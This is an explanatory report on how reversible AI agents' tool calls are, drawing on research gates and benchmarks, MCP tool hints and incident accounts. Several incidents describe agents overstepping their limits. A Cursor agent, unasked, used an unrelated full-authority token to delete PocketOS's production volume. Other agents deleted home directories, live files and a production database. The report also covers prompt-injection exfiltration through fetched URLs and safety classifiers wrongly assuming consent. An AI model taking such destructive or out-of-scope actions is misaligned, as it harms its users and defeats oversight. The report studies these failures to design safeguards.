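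The proof follows directly from the definitions, because the researchers define compensable actions as having a positive cost. The result applies only after the agent has acted. Before that, a better planner can choose a refundable ticket, ask about the date first, or leave the booking until last. Zhai and colleagues count postponing irreversible steps as a change to the tools or workflow, but an agent that plans well could do it with the tools it has.

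They also define a reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that a run of n steps should contain on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that cannot be undone. This holds only if agents use their tools about equally often. With three reading tools and one tool for sending email, the ratio is 0.75, and the formula predicts an average of at least three emails in 12 steps, though a careful agent might send one or none.

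Their experiment suggests that an agent can often repair one bad step without starting again. DeepSeek-V3 worked through tasks such as planning an event or a trip, and partway through, the user contradicted something the agent had already done. One method went back to the earliest conflicting action, compensated for it and continued from there. Another undid everything and restarted. An AI judge gave the two methods similar quality scores, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the restart discarded an average of 11.4 completed actions per run and the targeted repair only 0.8. An agent that knew the revised instructions from the start scored 3.79, which suggests that learning about changes early helps more than either kind of repair. All the tools were simulated, so every compensation worked as labelled, and the experiment didn't test whether real recipients would accept one, such as an apology.

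### POLAR's score for an undo sequence

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that looks for a way to undo a tool call before letting it run. A person first has to describe how each tool's effects could be reversed, using five relations. Each relation has a score between 0 and 1 for that person's confidence in the entry.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `inverse_of` | Another tool exactly undoes the effect | w |
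| `bounded_reversibility` | The tool can reverse its own effect while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| `compensates` | Another tool makes up for the effect at a stated loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| `irreversibly_consumes` | The call uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| `external_side_effect` | The call sends something outside, such as an email | 0 |

When the agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR reads the current state from the environment's database and the record of earlier calls. It works backwards through the proposed calls, looks for a way to undo each one, and joins these undo steps into a sequence. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. If POLAR finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it refuses the call.

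Suppose an agent proposes two changes to an airline booking. The first has a clean inverse with a confidence of 0.95. The second has only a compensation, with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 for the rebooking fee, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The combined score is the lower of the two, 0.72, so POLAR refuses both changes. If the agent also proposes to email the passenger, the combined score becomes 0, however easy the other steps are to undo.

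Kang and colleagues found only four distinct scores among the 979 plans that POLAR approved: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810. The last two are for compensations, and both are above the threshold. These numbers are only an illustration.

Scoring a sequence by its weakest step keeps several easy steps from hiding an irreversible one, but it ignores how losses add up. Ten compensations that each score 0.81 still score 0.81 together, even if the agent would have to pay a fee for each one. The score for a compensation also mixes confidence with cost, so 0.72 could mean a certain loss of 28%, or a free compensation that the writer is only 72% sure will work. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent running would probably want to treat these differently.

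Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran six models in each of the three domains, and for each of the 18 combinations they attempted 150 runs with the gate and 150 without it. The table gives the change in average task reward, which is scored from 0 to 1.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
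|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.111 | +0.182 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
| Retail | −0.100 | +0.029 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Telecom | +0.038 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

Reward rose with the gate in 8 of the 18 combinations. The two models that did best without the gate, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, lost reward in five of their six combinations. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. All six models are well behind the strongest ones in use in late 2026, so this pattern is not encouraging for putting such a gate around a leading model.

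POLAR's gains on the airline tasks may come from refusing changes rather than from finding undo sequences. The airline entries include no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, it refused almost every change to a booking. For Qwen3-8B, reward rose by 0.087 with this version and by 0.080 with the full one. The two estimates are too uncertain to rank, so refusing changes may work just as well. Refusal could raise the reward if many of the model's mistakes were changes it should not have made.

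Task reward also does not measure prevented harm, and Kang and colleagues did not label the 1,745 refused calls as harmful or harmless. Nearly half of the refusals were for external side effects, which in retail included returns and exchanges that customers often have good reason to request. An approval from POLAR means that the entries describe a way to undo the call, but POLAR never runs that undo sequence to check that it works.

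### Trying to undo real changes

Waghmare and Sufi carried out undo procedures on files, Git repositories, databases and browser tabs. They chose cases likely to reveal problems and used small artificial examples, so the results show how recovery can fail but not how often it does.

In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file after the software had saved a copy. In some cases, someone else then edited it too. The researchers compared three ways to remove the agent's edit, using four versions of the file that differed only in characters and line endings.

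- Restoring the whole saved file always brought back the original text. If someone else had edited a different paragraph afterwards, it erased that person's work in 4 of 4 versions.
- Restoring the file only if nobody had touched it since the agent's edit protected the later work in 4 of 4, but left the agent's mistake in place.
- A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit in 4 of 4. When both edits affected the same line, it made no change and left the conflict for a person.

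Restoring a saved copy can erase work done since it was made. This matters for overnight runs because hours may pass before anyone discovers a mistake. If an agent damages a shared file at one in the morning and colleagues start editing it at eight, restoring the saved copy at noon would destroy four hours of their work, even if the copy is complete and correct.

The Git experiment tested a tool whose draft label was R1. Git is a version-control system, and a commit adds a saved set of changes to a project's history. The documented undo, a soft reset, removes the latest commit from the branch and keeps the files. It worked for ordinary commits. When the agent committed in the middle of a merge, the reset restored the branch, the files and the list of staged changes, but not the markers of the pending merge. Without these markers, Git would record the next commit with no link to the branch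 being merged.

If a colleague had since added another commit, the same command removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest, and stopping if it wasn't, prevented this.

In a similar case in SQLite, a small database system, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table along with the row. This returned the database to its state before the agent started, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed. When the agent changed existing values, the tool committed the change before returning, so the database's rollback command could not reverse it. Recovery required a saved copy of the old values, which let the researchers restore a row as long as nobody had changed that row since.

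To test browsers, Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a test page, closed the tab, and tried to recover the text by reopening the page or using the browser's command for restoring closed tabs.

| Draft | Opening the page again | Restoring the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Restoring the tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, page saves nothing | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, page saves every change on the computer | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
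| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, page saves nothing | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The researchers controlled Safari through its normal windows and the other two browsers through automation software, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, closing a tab can be harmless or can destroy an hour of writing, and the call has the same name and arguments in both cases. The draft labels put closing a tab in R3 either way.

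### Knowing what there is to undo

All these procedures depend on an accurate record of what the agent did. If a connection fails after a server receives a call, the server may carry out the call without the agent receiving confirmation. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent renewing a subscription for $1,200. The payment goes through, but the reply is lost and the agent receives only a timeout error. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

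Sah and colleagues ran 12 business workflows in pairs. One run went normally, while in the other the server made the change but its confirmation never arrived. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Among the pairs where the normal run succeeded, agents completed only 46.7% of the interrupted runs correctly. When the software simply repeated failed calls, 53.3% of trials ended with a duplicate effect. The main study used two very small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, but the researchers report the same gap between normal and interrupted runs with commercial models.

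One remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to a call so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In the three workflows whose servers supported these keys, agents that could do the task normally always recovered when they used them. Six workflows had no protection against duplicates on the server, and in five, retrying created a duplicate every time, with or without a key. Only the server's developer can make the server check the key, so the agent's owner cannot fix this from the client.

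An agent may also act on false information that is discovered only much later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and rollback of outside effects such as payments as rarer still. Most of these systems don't record which decisions relied on which memories. If someone finds that an attacker planted a false record in the agent's memory, the owner might be able to reverse individual payments but can't tell which ones to reverse.

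### How far judges agree

The five classes are useful only if people can apply them consistently. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 150 of their 536 tools, including every tool with a draft label of R1 or R2. Sufi reviewed the tools himself, and for most of them he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. He left two tools unrated because he lacked evidence about how they worked.

Of the 148 ratings, 75 (51%) matched the draft label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The matches were spread very unevenly across the classes.

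| Draft label | Tools rated | Same class | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools labelled R0 or R4, but for 17 of the 80 tools in the three classes in between. These middle classes made up a larger share of the sample than of the full set of 536 tools, so the sample's overall agreement of 51% understates agreement across the full set. Weighting each class by its share of the full set gives about 74%.

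The review does not show how accurate the labels are. A coauthor is not an independent judge, and someone who approves suggestions in batches will probably miss some errors. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI system proposed R0 for a browser search tool after overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi originally planned a study with three reviewers, and they do not claim to have measured independent agreement.

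Still, the result for R1 is worrying. An agent may use tools in this class to change things without asking first, and the reviewer put 30 of the 31 in a higher class. Under the software's default policy, those 30 would then need approval instead of running under the client's ordinary rules. Using the draft labels would let an agent make many changes overnight that nobody could fully undo if the reviewer was right, but using the reviewer's classes would delay many harmless calls until morning if the labels were right.

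Waghmare and Sufi trace the disagreements to different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures. The answers depend on the account, the server's settings and the arguments of each call, so even a more careful reviewer could not have settled all of them from the list of tools alone.

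## Working out what a particular call will do

Many tools are harmless in one call and destructive in another. Judging a call therefore requires knowing its arguments, the current state of the system, which credential the agent is using, what automation the call will set off, and who will see the result. Zhai and colleagues treat a task's reversibility ratio as known before the agent starts, because in their theory it depends only on which tools the task uses. This is reasonable for `list_files`, since every call to it is harmless, but not for tools whose effects vary from call to call.

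### Arguments and state

One extra argument can turn a routine cleanup into a disaster. A post by Willison (2025) reproduces Claude's diagnosis after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The agent had run this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything inside them without a confirmation prompt. In one call, the first three folders listed sound like ordinary parts of a project, but the call also lists `~/`, which is shorthand for the user's entire home directory. A permission rule that allowed `rm` for cleaning up would also have allowed this call.

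Optional arguments are easy to overlook. An AI system proposed R0, the "no effect" class, for a browser search tool because it missed an optional argument that lets the tool write a file.

In SQL, the language for querying databases, a statement that begins with `SELECT` normally reads data. But it can also call functions that do more than read data, so a query such as `SELECT archive_old_orders()` could move thousands of rows. In the database system PostgreSQL, `SELECT ... INTO` creates a new table, and `SELECT pg_terminate_backend(...)` cuts off another user's connection.

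Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't accept the word `SELECT` as proof that a query only reads. Their software lowers a tool's class only when the arguments match a narrow, predefined form. The absence of alarming words such as `DROP` is not enough. They tested 58 of these rules, covering 40 tools, and the software returned the expected class in all 738 checks. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are right.

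The same call with the same arguments can have different effects depending on the state of the system it acts on. The command `git reset --hard` returns a project's tracked files to their state at the latest commit. This changes nothing if all work has been committed, but if someone has spent the afternoon editing without committing, it erases those edits, and Git usually has no copy of them.

Waghmare and Sufi found a milder version of this with a tool that only unstages changes, removing them from the list for the next commit. When a user had staged a whole file, adding the file again restored the list. When the user had staged an earlier version and kept editing, adding the file again staged the later version instead. The working file survived in both cases, but in the second, the next commit would have contained edits the user had not chosen to include.

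### Credentials, automation and audience

A server usually checks the credential sent with a call to determine what the call may do. The credential is often a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. A request to delete the production database should fail if the token covers only a test environment, but it succeeds if the token covers the whole account. The credential often doesn't appear in the call's arguments, and its name may not show how much it allows.

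A call can also set off automation that neither the agent nor the user had in mind. On Railway, a cloud hosting company, pushing code to a Git repository can start a deployment that changes what customers see on the website. In another repository, the same push would only upload commits. If a developer has set up cascading deletes in a database, removing a customer's row also removes all of that customer's orders. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a saved copy of a file does not lower the class of a call that triggers other automation.

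A call that appears only to read data can also send data out. Fetching a web page, for example, sends the page's address to whoever runs the website. An agent that has just read a customer list could fetch an address with the customers' names added to the end, and the site's owner would find the names in the server's logs.

Waghmare and Sufi's software guards against this by keeping a record of what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read data, the software classes any call that could send data out as R4 (irreversible), unless the owner has approved the destination. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier test runs, including 29 in which a prompt injection had succeeded and they could identify the harmful call. Requiring approval only for writes would have covered 18 of those 29 calls. The rule covered all 29, but it caught the additional 11 only because it treats web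 pages as a way for data to leave.

Across 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, the extra caution raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. The agent in every run was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. The researchers left out another 18 successful attacks because they could not tie them to a particular call. No calls were blocked during the runs, so the recordings cannot show what the agents would have tried next.

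### A test folder that led to live files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes the assignment as 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer had told the agent to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten repairs went smoothly. The last required the agent to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing, and the agent began by clearing out the old mirror.

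The first mistaken belief was that everything inside the old mirror belonged to the mirror. Besides 7,332 ordinary files, it held 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but lead to other folders elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the developer's live files.

The agent seems to have known that links were dangerous. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, it wrote its own deletion script in Python and meant the script not to follow symbolic links, the most familiar kind of link between folders. It wrongly assumed that this also covered junctions, another kind of link. Windows treats the two separately, and Python has separate functions to test for them. The script followed the junctions and deleted what it found in the folders they pointed to.

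Nobody could recover the files from the project's Git history either, because the script had also deleted the folders where Git keeps file contents and the history of changes. Git's index survived, but its list of 7,221 paths was not enough to rebuild the files.

The script removed 55,550 files at about 540 a second. Even someone watching closely who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost thousands. The agent reported the damage itself and asked the developer to stop and read its message.

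These details all come from one developer's Reddit post, which had disappeared by the time TechRadar published *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Several news outlets repeated the story, which is not independent confirmation. The technical explanation is still plausible, and it doesn't require the agent to have disobeyed. The agent had a legitimate reason to delete the mirror and took a precaution against deleting the wrong files.

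### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes an incident on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent in Cursor, a coding program, was using Claude Opus 4.6 to work in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and, without being asked, tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk hosted by Railway.

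The deletion rested on several mistaken beliefs, some of them held by people:

1. The agent assumed it could use any credential it found. It searched for a token that would let it make the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
2. Crane had assumed that this token could only add and remove web domains, because that was why the company had created it. In fact, it could also delete volumes.
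3. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. The volume contained the production database.
4. A customer with Railway's volume backups might reasonably expect them to survive the loss of the volume. Railway stored them with it, and the newest backup that Crane could recover was three months old.

A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

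The third belief comes from the explanation the agent gave when Crane later asked for one. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had checked neither the volume's ID nor Railway's documentation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. The agent may have produced a plausible reason after the fact, especially since Crane's question invited a confession.

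Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's about the request and about the agent finding the token on the user's machine, but differs on two points.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Railway's tokens all have full authority, and customers cannot limit them | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
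| The backups | The deletion destroyed the volume's backups | The deletion made them look unavailable in the interface, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite |

The disagreement about the token makes little difference to how dangerous the call was. In both accounts, the token could delete the production volume, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. If Railway is right about the narrower tokens, the same request should have failed with a token limited to the staging environment.

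Railway's *Postgres backups restores* supports Crane's description of the backups, as it warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Railway could still have kept offsite copies that customers could not see. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a post of 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used, but the customer could not have restored the database alone, and for more than 30 hours Crane did not know whether anyone could.

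Whether a deletion could be undone also depended on how it was made. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. An agent that had learned about the 48-hour window would have wrongly expected it to apply to its own API request.

That same month, another customer had lost a database volume in this way. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee points out that the documentation for the programming interface described the deletion as permanent. The PocketOS agent could have learned from the documentation that it could not undo the call, but not that the volume held production data. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface, so the same request now has a different effect. Anyone who keeps a list of what each call does has to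 update it when the service changes.

### Why no checker is right about every program

Some tools accept a whole program as an argument. A shell tool runs whatever commands the agent writes, a code interpreter runs programs in a language such as Python, and a SQL tool runs queries that can call stored functions. Calls to the same tool can therefore belong to different classes, and there is a mathematical proof that no checker can judge every call correctly.

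No checker can read every program and always tell whether running it would delete `budget.xlsx`. For any program P that has no access to the budget, one can write a program Q that runs P and then deletes the budget. Q deletes the budget exactly when P finishes, so a checker that worked on Q would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question correctly for every program.

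In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Under Rice's theorem, no checker can always tell whether a program sends data to a stranger, changes the customer table or deletes the budget.

Despite the theorem, most scripts that agents write are short, and a competent reader can tell what many of them do. The theorem also strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory and time. A client can stop any script after ten minutes, and running the script on an exact copy of everything it might read would then show, in principle, what it would do in that time. This is rarely practical when the script connects to other companies' servers.

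A checker for arbitrary programs must therefore either block every program it cannot prove safe, including many harmless ones, or assess each program on the available evidence and let some dangerous ones through. If a classifier classified a shell tool by its worst possible effect, the tool would be R4, and an overnight agent following Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policies could not use it even to list files.

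When a user switches to auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code drops any standing permission that it recognises as allowing arbitrary code to run. This includes blanket access to the shell, to interpreters such as `python` and `node`, and to the commands that run a project's own scripts. Narrow permissions, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in place. Anthropic admits that any list of risky permissions will be incomplete. For example, some formatters load plugins from the project folder, so even a permission that sounds narrow can let an agent run code it has just written.

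A more specific tool avoids much of the problem. A call to `delete_file` contains a path, and a client can check where the path leads and whether a backup exists without analysing a program. Specific tools are less flexible, though, because someone has to anticipate what the agent will need and build a tool for it.

### Reading the payload

The command `python cleanup.py` reveals almost nothing about what will happen, because that depends on the code in the file. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the code that will run, even if the agent wrote it to a file several calls earlier. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats them as one action. If a Python script assembles a shell command from pieces, the classifier is supposed to work out the assembled command before allowing the script.

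This makes it harder to hide a dangerous command behind a harmless one, but the text of a payload doesn't always determine its effect. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) reports on a user who asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove some temporary Python folders. The script was written for PowerShell, a Windows command program, and passed a path to an older one, `cmd.exe`. It used a backslash to mark the quotation marks around the path, which the two programs apparently interpreted differently. The script deleted the contents of the user's F: drive, including project files. The report is again based on one person's account on Reddit. A reviewer who knew only PowerShell's rules, or who looked only at the script's obvious purpose, could easily have approved it.

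The effect of a payload also depends on facts that aren't written in it. The deletion script in the junction case contained a precaution against links, which might have reassured a reviewer. The reviewer would have had to check the folder's contents to see that it was the wrong precaution.

Anthropic's classifier would have difficulty detecting this. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the results of those calls, so it would never receive a listing of the folder. Removing the results is sensible because attackers usually plant instructions there. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse on its test of overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and the tool results, apparently because much of the extra information was irrelevant or misleading.

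### Resolving paths and targets

A client can often work out what the names in a call refer to. It can expand `~/` to the full path of the home directory, follow a link to its destination, look up which project and environment a volume belongs to, or check whether a database address leads to production. It can then check whether the targets are within the scope of the task. This would have caught the Mac deletion, because the home directory is outside the project. In the junction case, resolving each folder's path before deleting its contents would have shown that the path led to the live files.

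The method works only if the client recognises everything that needs resolving. The junction script, for example, tried to detect links but missed the kind that mattered. Labels can also be wrong or ambiguous. If one volume holds both staging and production data, a lookup may return only "staging".

A correct check can be out of date by the time the call runs. Before deleting a folder, a client might check that it contains no uncommitted work, then wait a minute for another process to finish. If a colleague saves new edits during that minute, the deletion will destroy them. Locking the folder, or having the server repeat the check at the moment of deletion, prevents this, but many tools offer neither option.

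An agent also can't learn what the user wanted by resolving a target. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent could have looked up who owned the job, but not which of several jobs the user meant.

### Previews and dry runs

Some software can report what a command would do before doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would remove. Waghmare and Sufi ran two previews of file edits, and neither changed the files. A database client can often run a change inside a transaction, see how many rows it affected, and roll it back. This does not work with a tool that commits each change immediately, such as the SQLite tool in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment.

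Railway lets users preview changes to a whole system, a feature it calls staged changes. When a user adds a service or removes a database on the dashboard, Railway collects the changes and shows the difference, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys them. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to the API, which bypasses the preview, so the feature offered no protection.

During an unattended run, something also has to read the preview and act on it. Software is enough for a simple limit, such as "stop if this would delete more than 100 files". Such a limit would probably have stopped the cleanup in the junction case. But the legitimate part of that cleanup alone was 7,332 files, and a user who expected that many might have set the limit too high to help much. Comparing the paths would have been more informative than counting them.

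A command can also sound like a preview but make changes. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* on a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database toolkit Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address.

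Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of files. This deleted users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, and two tables were not recreated because they weren't in the old files. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources. A client that allowed commands with "diff" in their name, on the assumption that they only compare, would have allowed this one. The danger came from an argument that marked the live database as disposable, and resolving the address would have shown which database it was.

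Trial runs can fail in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script to clean up temporary files left by other agents. The agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders, and the script correctly identified the home directory as dangerous. But the test's own cleanup step used the same variable name, which still pointed to the home directory, so it deleted that directory. The test was itself an unchecked program with permission to delete real files. Guillemot recovered most of his data.

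A preview normally covers only the system that produces it. A preview of a database update can count the affected rows, but it won't usually show that another program watches those rows and emails every customer whose record changes.

### Emulation and working on copies

Researchers have also tried replacing the real tools with imitations. ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) used a language model to emulate the tools, so researchers could look for risky behaviour without touching real accounts. Later test environments, such as AgentDojo in 2024 and τ²-bench in 2025, keep a simulated state that the agent's calls change. If an agent cancels a booking in one of these, the booking is gone from the simulation, and a program can check the records at the end.

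These systems were built to test agents before people rely on them, and using them to predict a live call is harder. A language model emulating Railway's programming interface in April 2026 would probably have replied that the volume had been deleted. It would have had no basis for mentioning production data or the backups unless someone had supplied those facts. An emulator's answer can easily rest on the same mistaken assumption as the agent's call, in which case it makes the agent more confident in a call that is no safer than before.

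Running the call on a copy of the real system gives better evidence. If the agent tries a query on a copy of the database, the stored functions and cascading deletes run as they would on the original. But the copy has to be separate from the live system. In the junction case, the mirror was meant to let the agent test repairs without touching live files, but the junctions connected the mirror to those files. Similarly, a copied shop database may still hold the password for the real email service, in which case a test order will email a real customer. Copies also take time and storage, and nobody can copy an outside company's payment system.

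### How well models predict consequences

Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger, such as deleting something or overwriting a shared branch's history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which did not authorise overwriting the history.

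This suggests that current models can often predict a call's effect from its text but are worse at judging whether the call is permitted. But the 52 actions probably include too few mistakes like the one in the junction case. Anthropic drew them from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which favours actions whose danger a person could see. Also, 17% of 52 is only about nine misses, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

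Missing information can limit a model as much as a lack of ability. Kang and colleagues compared their own gate with a critic, a language model that labels each call in one word, "reversible" or "irreversible". Its prompt contains the tool's name, the arguments and the type of service (such as an airline), but not the current state or the credential. For a call like `git reset --hard`, even an excellent model would have to guess, because the answer depends on whether anyone has uncommitted work.

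An agent can look for the missing facts itself if it knows that it needs them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act. In one example, a user asks a travel-booking agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The request is reasonable and every tool works, but the next flight may have no window seats. A careful agent checks for one before cancelling, because otherwise the user could be left without a flight.

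*AgentAbstain* separates cases like this, where the agent has to use its tools to discover the problem, from cases where the instruction and tool descriptions already reveal it. To score an agent, the test checks whether its calls include the action it should have withheld, and a language model judges its final reply. Both checks are useful because an agent can write a sensible warning to the user after cancelling the flight.

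## What a tool's own description tells the client

The server's author already knows much of what the client tries to find out by reading scripts, resolving paths and running previews. For example, `delete_file`'s author knows whether it moves a file to a recycle bin or destroys it. MCP's annotations let authors pass on some of this knowledge, but even an honest author can answer only a few yes/no questions.

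### The four hints

The Model Context Protocol schema defines four hints, and the protocol's maintainers give an example of how a client might use each one.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default if missing | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the permission prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | True | Show a warning before the call |
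| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only if the tool is not read-only. If a tool's author leaves the hints out, the client should assume that the tool may make changes, including destructive ones, have further effects when repeated, and interact with the outside world. A client that follows these defaults would ask for approval even before running an unlabelled `list_files`. Overnight, nobody would be there to approve the call, so the missing hints could delay a harmless job until morning.

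"Destructive" has a narrow meaning here because the schema contrasts it with "additive". A tool that emails ten thousand customers deletes nothing, so its author can honestly mark it as non-destructive.

Server authors can also get the idempotent hint wrong. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a 2026 post on Daniel Vaughan's blog about Codex, gives sample labels for them to follow. It marks `delete_user` as not idempotent and `send_webhook`, which sends an automatic message to another system, as idempotent. Both labels look wrong by the schema's definition. Deleting the same user again normally changes nothing more, while sending a webhook again delivers a second message unless the recipient discards duplicates. A client that relied on the webhook label might repeat a call if the confirmation was lost, which is how agents in Sah and colleagues' tests produced duplicate effects.

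The current revision of the specification dates from July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints since the previous revision in November 2025, but another change makes the idempotent hint more important. If a connection breaks during a response, the client can no longer resume that response and has to send the call again as a new request, which may duplicate the effect of the first.

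### The dispute over hints that nobody can verify

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the original proposal for annotations, and the protocol adopted them in March 2025. While the proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer answered that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

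According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, the specification is a compromise in which all annotations are hints, clients must distrust them by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) keeps the requirement of default distrust in the current revision. The schema's wording, that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers, is closer to Hosmer's position.

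The cautious defaults strengthen Spahr-Summers's objection. A client that follows them assumes the worst when a hint is missing, so a hint can only confirm that assumption, as "destructive: yes" does, or relax it, as "read-only: yes" does. Any hint that changes the client's behaviour therefore makes it less careful, and so requires trust in the server. A warning from an untrusted server is still useful to a client that ignores the defaults, since that client might otherwise run the tool without asking.

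The protocol leaves clients to work out which servers to trust. The maintainers report that most clients trust any server that has been installed. These clients therefore treat a server someone found online last week the same as one the company's own engineers built and run.

### How clients use the hints

Codex uses the hints in a tool's description to decide which calls need approval. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, which cites OpenAI's documentation, Codex may approve read-only tools automatically under its more permissive settings but always asks for approval if a tool is marked destructive. If a tool has both labels, Codex treats it as destructive.

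Users can also block all destructive tools, or all open-world tools, from a particular app. According to the post, these blocks apply to tools whose descriptions include the relevant hint. It is less clear whether they also cover tools with no hints, which the protocol's defaults would class as both destructive and open-world. Anyone relying on a block overnight would be safer testing that case first.

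Codex can remember an approval for the rest of a session. It records the server, the connector and the tool's name, but not the arguments. So if a user approves deleting one duplicate file and has Codex remember the approval, Codex won't ask again before deleting other files with the same tool during that session.

Dumbris, in *MCP Tool Annotations*, describes how several other products use the read-only hint:

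- VS Code's Copilot asks for confirmation before any tool that lacks the hint and runs read-only tools without asking.
- ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool "READ" or "WRITE", and uses "WRITE" if the hint is missing.
- Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel and other tools one at a time, so that two changes don't conflict.
- GitHub's server has a mode that offers only read-only tools.

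Dumbris promotes a proxy that enforces rules based on annotations, so he has an interest in their wider use. The maintainers confirm his figure that about 17% of users turn on GitHub's mode.

The same wrong hint would cause different problems in these products. If an author mistakenly marks a file-editing tool as read-only, Copilot could run it without asking. Claude Code could run two edits to the same file at once, and one might overwrite the other. In ChatGPT, the user would see a misleading label.

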